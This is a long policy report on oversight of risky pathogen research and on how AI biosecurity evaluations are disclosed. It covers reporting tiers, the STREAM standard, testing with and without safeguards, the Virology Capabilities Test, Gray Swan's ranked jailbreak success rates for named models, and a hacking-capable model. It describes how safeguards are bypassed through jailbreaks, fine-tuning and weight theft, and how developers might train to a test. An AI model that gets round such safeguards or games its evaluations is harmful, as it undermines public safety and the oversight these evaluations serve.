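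Both policies relied heavily on scientists to notice that their own work was risky. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies that few of his colleagues knew much about the advisory board, and that many thought the rules were for people working on obviously alarming problems. A fixed list also leaves gaps. In 2005, researchers published a mathematical model of what would happen if botulinum toxin entered the milk supply. They did no laboratory work, so rules built around experiments would probably have missed their paper. Imperiale and Relman, who had sat on the board during the H5N1 dispute, described the paper as typical of a growing kind of research by people who seldom encounter biosecurity oversight.

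Journals remained free to publish. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had seemed worrying enough to need a technical assessment, and that the journal had rejected none of them because of the risk. Perhaps none was very dangerous, or perhaps an editor will rarely reject a good paper over a hypothetical attack. Imperiale thought it unfair to expect journals to screen for danger, because neither editors nor reviewers are trained to do it. He argued that funders should identify risky projects at the start.

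A scientist who realised late that a manuscript might be dangerous had no clear procedure to follow. Carrie Wolinetz, then at NIH, said an email to the agency could lead to internal discussions and possibly a review by the advisory board. She thought such cases were too rare to justify a formal process. The board had reviewed only six manuscripts since 2004.

### The funding pause

In October 2014 the government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, which changes an organism to give it a new or stronger trait, while it worked out new rules. Much of this research is harmless. The pause covered only experiments that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The pause gave officials no say over results that researchers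 already had.

The NIH still had to decide which experiments the pause covered, and in 2016 an internal committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that members discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then let it proceed without deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, and its account doesn't establish that the experiments did any harm. But the committee's decision about risk was contestable, and outsiders could examine its reasoning only years later, when the emails became public.

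### Four projects and an unnamed panel

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had already required department-level review and approval before funding H5N1 proposals expected to produce certain bird-flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. In 2017 the White House recommended a similar review for a wider class of pathogens, and HHS adopted its own version that December, ending the funding pause.

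The new framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are microbes that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent and that are likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness. It excluded natural strains, however dangerous. NIH first judged a proposal's scientific merit, then referred the project to an HHS panel if it seemed to fall under the framework. The panel weighed the risks and benefits, asked whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and advised on funding. It also considered whether the scientists would communicate their results responsibly, but it could not block the eventual paper.

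The panel reviewed only four projects before the framework ended. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, published by the HHS agency that coordinated the reviews, gives the outcomes:

- NIH referred two bird-flu projects in 2018. The panel approved both with changes meant to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and NIH released the money in 2019.
- NIH referred part of a larger flu programme in 2019. The panel did not accept the work on enhanced pathogens as proposed, and NIH funded only the rest.
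- NIH referred another project in 2024. The panel again did not accept the enhanced-pathogen work as proposed, and NIH funded none of the project.

GAO reports that over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list. Most did not need to go to the panel, because work with a dangerous microbe does not necessarily make it more dangerous. But four is still a small number. Scientists may have proposed few such experiments, or NIH may have read the definition narrowly. Some scientists may also have dropped the riskiest part of a proposal before it reached the panel, which NIH's procedures allowed. Only the last explanation would mean that the framework prevented dangerous work that its record does not show.

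The public learned from *Science* in early 2019 that the panel had approved two projects at the laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands that had started the H5N1 dispute. In *The Washington Post*, opponents criticised officials for not disclosing the approvals. HHS and NIH soon publicised the projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

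Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, set out the critics' case in January 2020 in *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research*. White House guidance had told agencies to be transparent about these projects "to maximum extent possible". Yet nobody outside government knew who had sat on the panel, whether it included the promised experts in ethics, law and biosecurity, or what risks and benefits it had found. Inglesby wanted HHS to publish its assessment and let the public comment before releasing any money.

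Officials said they kept the panel members' names secret to protect people. In 2022 HHS gave House Republicans some of the names, but only in confidence because of "personal security concerns", according to The Federalist's *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open, chair says* (2022). U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that officials cited threats to staff and withheld the names even from Congress's auditor. Reviewers had good reason to worry by then, because people were arguing bitterly about whether a laboratory had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but the secrecy had begun before the pandemic.

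The Food and Drug Administration told GAO that it did not publish more about its risk reviews because no rule required it to. NIH and ASPR pointed to the general information already on their websites. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supported publishing more in general terms, but said agencies should consider security risks and private or commercial information.

Critics replied that HHS could be much more open without endangering its reviewers. NIH publishes the names of the scientists who judge ordinary grant applications, and since 2025 it has also published the membership of universities' biosafety committees. Even if HHS had to keep the names on this panel secret, it could say what kinds of expertise the members had and how they applied their criteria, as GAO recommended in 2023. In a small field, a detailed description can identify a person, and a full risk assessment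 might reveal how to misuse the research. These risks justify editing the assessment before publishing it, but not withholding all of the reasoning.

The panel's chairman, Chris Hassell, acknowledged that its process needed to be more transparent, according to the House Republicans. HHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations, and by December 2025 it had not carried them out. GAO also found that HHS agencies were already reporting to the White House the outcomes of their dual-use reviews and the steps taken to reduce risk. The agencies could have published a version of this information without repeating the analysis.

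### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It covered more agents and sorted research into two categories. Institutions and funding agencies would review ordinary dual-use projects, while work that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen would also need review at department level. Scientists would still follow an agreed risk plan when they communicated their results.

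That July, Wolinetz, who had by then left government, told senators that the existing American system was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. Wolinetz (2024) also observed that each policy was a response to the obvious threat of its time, which helps explain why the rules kept changing as officials' main worry moved from bioterrorism to laboratory accidents.

The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not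 covered. The order did not address what journals could print.

The replacement rules took more than fourteen months. Meanwhile, 40 projects stood idle, about half of them on tuberculosis, the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics found the focus on tuberculosis strange because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

### The July 2026 policy

On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more transmissible and changing which hosts it can infect. NIH probably could not have funded either H5N1 experiment under this rule.

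Projects that might produce one of these outcomes go to a new independent review body, which advises the funding agency. Applicants must declare in writing whether their work could qualify, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy still gives the government no general power to stop a paper from being published. A project's risk plan may require the scientists to warn a journal before submitting a manuscript or to limit how they share information, and these terms can become conditions of the grant. The policy offers journals only suggestions, such as that editors "could consider" reviewing worrying manuscripts more strictly than usual. ASPR stresses in its summary that the policy is not meant to impede publication.

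However, the policy lets reviewers consider publication much earlier. Its definition of serious harm to society "could include an information hazard", so a funder could refuse to pay for an experiment because of what people might learn from it, even if the laboratory would keep the microbe perfectly secure.

The policy is much less strict about computational research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design new forms of biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. The White House is to convene a group to monitor advances that combine biology and AI, but the policy gives the group no power to review them.

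The new body should be more transparent than the HHS panel. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive material. It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy doesn't specify to whom. The policy also doesn't expressly require the body to publish its reasons, which were half of what Inglesby had asked for.

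By early December 2026, nobody outside government could judge how well this would work. ASPR had disclosed only that a government-funded research centre would administer the body, and was still promising details "at a later date". Agencies had until 18 October to set up the body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant-holders, requires the suspended projects to wait until both are in place.

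SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules disliked the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

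A later administration could rewrite the 2026 policy, as this one rewrote its predecessor's. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senator Rand Paul reported to the full Senate in September 2025, would instead create a review board by law. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would take further legislation.

### Early review compared with late redaction

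Early review has at least changed some experiments. The HHS panel altered two projects and turned down the riskiest work in two others, whereas both H5N1 papers were published despite the advisory board's attempt to redact them in 2011. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of early review, because the government controlled the funding for all four projects but had no similar power over the journals. However, the government's control over funding is also the main argument for acting early.

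Reviewing proposals works badly when the danger comes as a surprise. In 2001 Australian researchers accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, as Tu recounts. A panel reading their proposal might have seen nothing to worry about. The 2026 policy requires scientists who get a prohibited result by accident to stop work and report it within 24 hours, but it has no special rule for the data they already have. They would face much the same choice as Fouchier and Kawaoka, and there is still no system for selective sharing. Scientists can also now post a draft online before any editor sees it, so a journal's caution may come too late.

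Moving the decision earlier also changed what the public could see. The advisory board had published its reasons for wanting redaction, so anyone could argue with them. The HHS panel left scientists free to publish their methods but kept its own reasoning private. Someone trying to judge whether the government was managing the risk well arguably needed that reasoning more than the methods.

Nobody has shown that either approach prevented an attack or an accident. Four reviews are too few to reveal a pattern, and outsiders cannot check whether the changes to the approved projects made them much safer. The benefits lost by refusing a project are just as uncertain. GAO interviewed eight experts, who split evenly on whether this kind of research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Seven of the eight could not name an outbreak or accident that the research had definitely caused, while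 the other blamed it for COVID-19.

A useful test would be to find out whether another laboratory did the refused experiments anyway, perhaps with private or foreign money. Outsiders cannot do this for the project refused in 2024, because the government does not publish proposals it declines to fund.

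## Biology evaluations of AI: proposed reporting tiers and what is published

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, proposes sorting the contents of an evaluation by who should see them: the public, a trusted network, or only the few people responsible for the model. In 2012 the US government could not work out how to set up a similar arrangement, which would have given the full H5N1 papers only to the people who needed them.

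The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. These companies know their tests better than most outsiders do, but a bad result would embarrass them. The Forum calls the tiers its members' preliminary thinking, drawn from discussions with experts. The tiers are therefore better evidence of what developers would accept than of what the public needs.

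The tiers follow a cautious rule that evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this will not create an information or attention hazard. Read literally, the rule might prevent publication even in the earlier example, where the reviewer, Ana, expected publication to prevent $10 million of damage and cause $2 million, because she was not confident that it would cause no harm.

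### What each tier contains

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, general method, participants' backgrounds, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\* |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\*, general account of how testers enhanced the model\* |
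| Private | The developer and others responsible for managing the risk, sometimes including government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets |

An asterisk marks an item that may move to another tier depending on the result.

Readers of the public tier would learn whether the test was a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or a controlled trial, how much biology the participants knew, and how risky the evaluators judged the model with and without its safeguards. A report on a benchmark would also include one sample question, redacted if necessary. The Forum argues that this information lets researchers compare studies and gives the public some reason to trust them, while helping an attacker very little.

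A threat model, which belongs to the second tier, describes who might attack, how, and where AI would help them. A complete one can come close to a plan for an attack. The Forum therefore wants experts to discuss threat models among themselves, with most details of the gravest threats kept even from those experts.

Some detailed methods belong in the second tier because they contain hazardous material, and others because they are a company's property. Only the first reason concerns preventing an attack, and readers cannot tell which reason applies to a missing method unless the developer explains.

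The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies from the public. The STREAM reporting standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, instead advises evaluators to disclose as much as they safely can about how they designed the task, because volunteers have to work on a harmless substitute for the real thing and the substitute may be a poor one. A study can find no uplift because the AI model is unhelpful or because the researchers chose the wrong task, and readers need a description of the task to judge which.

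The third tier includes any specific method of getting dangerous help from a particular model. The Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as twelve months. It would also keep training data private, although a developer could announce that it had left out a whole subject, such as virology.

The US government failed to build an equivalent of the second tier for flu in 2012. The Forum lists the kinds of people who might belong to a trusted network but gives no procedure for admitting them or for dealing with leaks. Building such a network should be easier for AI than it was for flu, because a few companies and government institutes do much of the testing, whereas laboratories all over the world monitor flu. But a small network whose members are chosen by developers could easily leave out the developers' critics.

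### Results that change the rules

The asterisks matter because evaluators often can't tell how sensitive a report will be until they have the results. A score on a troubleshooting test is usually harmless to publish, but if the same test showed that a model could help with a new kind of biological threat, the Forum might want even the general finding withheld.

The Forum's advice is unclear on whether to name a publicly available model that has an exploitable weakness. In one passage it recommends naming a model if it is publicly available, because outside security experts can then help to reduce the danger. In another it advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk, and it makes no exception for publicly available models.

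The Forum also reports that some experts argue for a higher standard of openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If the model really lacks the ability, describing the test gives away less. Outsiders also need the evidence, because the developer may rely on the claim to justify releasing the model. If a model does cross a danger threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

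The second ground is stronger. A list of dangerous questions with correct answers is equally useful to an attacker whatever the model scored, so a model's failure does not make every part of the test harmless. But a developer has an obvious interest in reporting that its model is safe, and much less interest in falsely reporting that it is dangerous, so readers have more reason to check a claim of safety. A developer that admits to a dangerous ability will usually also claim that its safeguards contain the danger, and that claim needs evidence too.

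The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most openly about elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Many wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was not enough agreement to put these in the public tier. The Forum suggests that evaluators might publish something more general, such as how many hours they spent or whether they gave the model tools. Hours are a weak measure of quality, because a team can spend a month on prompts that don't work, but readers could at least see if a developer had spent only an afternoon.

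### What STREAM asks a public report to contain

STREAM, published in August 2025, starts from what a sceptical reader would need. Its authors came mostly from outside the companies, including from METR, Stanford and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI developers. The standard's 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what the test measures, which kind of attacker it concerns, and a sample question.
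- **Construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, and how graders settled disagreements.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what they did to get its best performance.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, with margins of error and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** how human experts did, who they were, and how much time and help they had.
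- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and whether its staff disagreed.

McCaslin and colleagues give practical reasons for some of these details. They ask for the best score where it is informative because a single very dangerous answer could matter more than a mediocre average. They ask how long the safety team had to consider the results because some companies have allowed only days. They also want a forecast of how much better the model might do within three to six months, as users find new ways to improve it, and a longer-term forecast if the developer plans to release the weights.

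Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion. This standard is demanding, but it measures only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for describing a useless test, and the description would let outsiders see that the test was useless.

Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for leaving out hazardous details if an independent body vouches for them in the report. For McCaslin and colleagues, these details include how to acquire a weapon, how to complete a critical step of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. This is stricter than the Forum's second tier because it requires a public statement from a named party outside the company, whereas sharing information with a trusted network does not by itself tell the public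 anything.

Omissions matter because each missing detail leaves open another explanation for a low score, and some of those explanations would mean that the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 30% on a biology test and concludes that the model is safe. The model may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused to answer, or the testers may have used poor prompts. Even if the 30% is accurate, readers can't judge it without knowing how experts scored, since they may have scored only 25%.

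Refusals have caused this difficulty. When SecureBio ran a test about high-risk human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did very well on the few it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have made the model appear to lack knowledge of the subject.

Developers' reports fell well short of STREAM in the months before it appeared. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives to each other. The best-reported test for Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one of the three reports, so each company could have improved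 its reporting by adopting practices from the others.

None of the three printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. All three developers belong to the Forum, which had recommended printing a sample question only weeks or months earlier. Their failure to follow this advice, the mildest the Forum had given, suggests they may be slow to adopt anything stricter.

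Reed and colleagues assessed the companies against STREAM, a standard they had helped to write, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The three reports they chose date from spring 2025 and were unusually detailed for the time. They had the impression that reporting was improving.

### Results with and without safeguards

Under STREAM, a report should state which safeguards were on during a test, and ideally the model should be tested both with and without them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, make the full case for reporting both results.

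Results from testing a model without safeguards matter because attackers may get past the safeguards. They can use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, misuse a service that lets customers train the model further, or steal the model. Results from testing with safeguards show how well the safeguards work, but only against the attacks that testers tried.

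Either result can mislead without the other. A model that always refuses dangerous requests looks safe until somebody finds a new jailbreak. A model that answers every dangerous request looks alarming, but may not know enough for its answers to be of use. Bowen and colleagues set out the four combinations:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to offer as a service or release with open weights | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
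| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe as a restricted service, if the company also protects the weights from theft | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. Google reported Gemini 1.5 results only with safeguards, even though customers could easily remove them by retraining the model. Anthropic reported Claude 3 and 3.5 results only for a "low-refusal" version, and did not say how often it still refused. OpenAI's report on o1 compared both versions. Tests of newer models can be ambiguous too. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the external biology filter, but the model itself still refused many of the tasks, so a reader told only that "safeguards were off" would have misunderstood the result.

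Another reason to test a model both with and without safeguards is that the version without them does not always score highest. McCaslin and colleagues note that the safeguarded version of o1 did better than the unrestricted one on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removes refusals can also damage a model's abilities.

Publishing results from both before and after safeguards carries some risk. A large gap between the two reassures ordinary users, but attackers can also learn from it how much they would gain by breaking the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would manage this risk by setting a low minimum for disclosure to the public and a high one for disclosure to governments. Developers would at least publish whether a model crossed a stated threshold, and would give the detailed methods and results to a government body when security prevented full publication.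 The Forum's public tier likewise includes the general level of risk before and after safeguards, so developers and their critics agree on this point, at least in principle.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good case for trying out the tiers, because its makers published a worrying result while withholding nearly all the questions. Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC ran the study, Chow reports in TIME (*AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the test has become one of the three publicly described biology benchmarks that AI companies use most often.

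The test's questions are about what went wrong in a virology experiment, or what to do next. Junior scientists get this sort of help from experienced colleagues, and much of it never appears in textbooks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the test's makers dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

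The test's makers focused on methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and left out a small amount of material that they considered too hazardous. This dealt with part of the publication problem before the test existed, but it also means that a model's score provides no direct information about the most dangerous material.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on their own questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. A year later, in April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

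The experts' average was low because the correct answers represent the consensus of a few virologists, which individual specialists were surprisingly bad at guessing. SecureBio suggests that models do better because they have absorbed the written opinions of many experts. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model gives advice experts would agree on, but weaker evidence that a novice could carry it out. Active Site's trial found that novices in a real laboratory gained little from mid-2025 models.

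Small changes in the test can also hide a model's progress. For its o3 report, OpenAI used an early version of the test in which the model picked one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a version that requires the model to find *every* correct answer. On that version, as Reed and colleagues point out, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. OpenAI named the format but did not explain that an easier format might hide an improvement, although that explanation would not have helped an attacker.

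The tiers would divide the test roughly as follows.

| Part of the test | Where the Forum's tiers would put it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, format, number of questions | Public | Published |
| Experts' backgrounds and scores | Public | Published |
| Names and scores of the models | Public, unless the result is too sensitive | Published |
| A sample question | Public, if harmless or redacted | Published |
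| General account of elicitation | Trusted networks, perhaps with a summary for the public | SecureBio's 2026 report on GPT-5.5 gives the main settings |
| The remaining questions and answers | Private, or sometimes trusted networks | Not on general release |
| A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Private until fixed | Not part of the test |

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* printed the sample question. According to a SecureBio project FAQ that is apparently for this test, access will not be open to everyone, but SecureBio may grant it on certain conditions.

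SecureBio is stricter than the Forum in one respect. The Forum's private tier assumes that the developer is the natural party to trust with secrets, whereas SecureBio does not give developers the answers to its private tests and keeps some questions from everyone outside the organisation. It also reports only overall scores, so that a company cannot work out which questions its model got wrong and train it to pass. These precautions protect the measurement more than they protect the public from an attack. If developers could train for the test, its results would soon stop being reliable evidence of what their models can do.

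Publication seems to have done some good. xAI added safeguards to its models as a result of the study, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. The Center helped create the test, so it has some interest in reporting that the study had an effect. No one published the comparison with experts until more than a year after Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the typical expert, became available in February 2024. The announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* uses this delay to argue for more rigorous testing before release.

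However, a very large audience learned from news coverage that chatbots could help with difficult virology. Bostrom would class this as an attention hazard, even though the coverage gave no dangerous instructions. It is hard to say how much harm this did. The models were already on sale, so a person with the relevant skills could have discovered their usefulness by asking them a few questions. But someone who had never considered using them this way might have got the idea from a headline, and keeping the test questions private does not prevent that.

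### When silence gives the result away

Publication rules that depend on the result have a weakness, because if developers publish reassuring results in detail and say nothing about worrying ones, readers will learn to infer a worrying result when nothing is published.

Suppose a company tests 100 models and finds that 20 are dangerous. Before seeing any reports, an outsider would put the chance that a given model is dangerous at 20%. If the company then publishes results only for the 80 safe models, the outsider can infer that every model without a report is dangerous, even though the details remain secret.

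Companies also leave out results because they are short of time or want to protect a trade secret, which makes a missing report harder to interpret. If the company withheld 20 of the 80 reassuring results along with the 20 alarming ones, a model with no report would have a 50% chance of being dangerous, which is still a strong hint. A missing report would tell the public nothing only if the company withheld all 80, and then the public would have no evidence about any model.

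The Forum partly avoids the problem, because a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold could still announce the overall level of risk, so readers wouldn't have to infer it from silence. The problem is greater for smaller details, because the Forum suggests that evaluators might sometimes conceal which branch of biology they tested, depending on what they found. If a company's reports have always named virology and the next one mentions only "biology", attentive readers will wonder what happened in virology. They might guess wrongly, but an attacker loses little by following up a wrong guess, while an honest critic can't base an argument on one.

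The most direct remedy is for developers to decide what they will publish before they see any results. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to register in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider, how they will interpret their scores. Developers could do the same for disclosure. They might promise, for example, always to publish the verdict, the score and the general method, and never to publish the full set of questions or any working jailbreak. Readers could then infer nothing about the result from an omission, because the developer would have left out the same information whatever the result. Laws that specify what developers must publish could serve the same purpose.

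A fixed rule will eventually require a company either to publish something it would rather hide or to withhold something harmless. No company can foresee everything a test might uncover, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. But if the company itself decides what counts as an emergency, it can again choose which results to publish.

It would help if someone other than the developer decided what to withhold. SecureBio decides what hazardous information to leave out of its own reports by consulting outside experts or a list of material it has already judged that models should refuse to provide. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers and discloses whether the missing material significantly affects its conclusions.

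Companies could instead delay every detailed result by the same amount of time, as security researchers often do with software flaws. If all companies published their methods six months after releasing a model, readers could infer nothing from a missing method in the third month. But outsiders couldn't check a safety claim during the months when a new model was spreading fastest.

The problem is greatest for a model that only a few organisations can use, because attackers cannot test it themselves and the absence of published results may be their best clue to what it can do.

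### Naming the models that break

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, takes a very different approach from the Forum's and publishes every result with the model's name in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By early December 2026, the tracker's public website had reports on 78 models, and Gray Swan had measured how well the safeguards of 54 of them withstood attempts to get help with biological weapons. Single attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

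Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break the safeguards of unnamed models, and then reveals the rankings. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. That competition was not confined to biology.

The Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models. It would even have them tell only trusted networks that a model can be exploited, whether or not they name the model. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, as the Forum would want, but it also publishes a list of named models ranked by weakness, which clearly shows attackers which ones to target.

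The list probably saves a determined attacker little time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 to have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 11 for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and Gray Swan draws its attacks from skilled competitors, so an amateur would probably need many more. But someone capable of breaking either model may save only an afternoon by knowing which is easier to break.

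A break rate also measures only half of what Bowen and colleagues consider necessary, since a model with weak safeguards is not much use to a terrorist if it knows little biology. Scores for biological knowledge are public too. In 2026, SecureBio launched a dashboard with all its scores for models from nine companies, including those on the Virology Capabilities Test. A regulator could compare the two websites to find the models that most urgently need better safeguards, and an attacker could use the same comparison to choose a model. Neither organisation has published anything that looks very dangerous alone, which suggests that evaluators should consider what others have already published before deciding what to release.

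Gray Swan's practice of naming models lets customers compare them and makes it harder for a company to advertise safeguards that don't work. Publishing every result also avoids the problem of silence, because bad scores appear alongside good ones. The Forum's alternative is to withhold findings about an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. That works for a single jailbreak, which a developer can block, but it is harder to apply to a failure rate. Even the best model in the November competition failed occasionally, so an evaluator who waited for a rate of zero might never publish.

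## Claude Mythos Preview: publishing a hacking capability in stages

The Frontier Model Forum's advice to withhold a weakness until the developer has fixed it resembles a long-standing practice in computer security. Anthropic relied on that practice in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It immediately published its conclusion and many test scores, let about fifty organisations use the model, and withheld nearly all the software flaws the model had found.

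### The announcement

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, claims that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

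*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, compared the model with its predecessors. One test used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from one to five. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten up-to-date targets, but the earlier models never got past level three.

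Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model helps novices a great deal, but it is only an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues did not report how often such requests failed, or what the same engineers could have done with an older model.

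The news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the 244-page system card as Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling. Most outsiders could not run the model, so they relied on Anthropic's documents to learn what it could do. Attackers could read those documents too. Carlini and colleagues reported that a thousand runs on one operating system cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen flaws. That figure could help a software company plan its defence or a criminal group plan an attack.

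The warning did get governments' attention. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). By early May the White House was considering rules on the release of new models, and an executive order on testing for hacking ability followed in June.

### The flaws that Anthropic withheld

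More than 99% of the flaws had no patch for users to install, so Carlini and colleagues described a few patched flaws and discussed the others only in general terms. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

They were following coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, sets a deadline for fixing it, and then publishes the details. Maintainers would have less reason to hurry if they expected the flaw to stay secret. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the industry convention as 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

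The details of a flaw become less dangerous as users install the patch. As an invented example, suppose a flaw affects a million servers and the number still unpatched halves every 15 days. Publishing the details on the day of the patch would expose all one million servers, compared with 125,000 if they were published 45 days later.

Instructions for making a virus more contagious, by contrast, would work as well ten years after publication as on the first day, because nobody can send out a patch for the human body. A vaccine is the nearest equivalent to a patch, but it takes much longer to develop and distribute. However, CSIS points out that hackers can carry out an entire operation online, whereas biologists need materials and laboratories. A leaked software flaw can therefore cause harm sooner than a leaked biological method, but usually for a shorter time.

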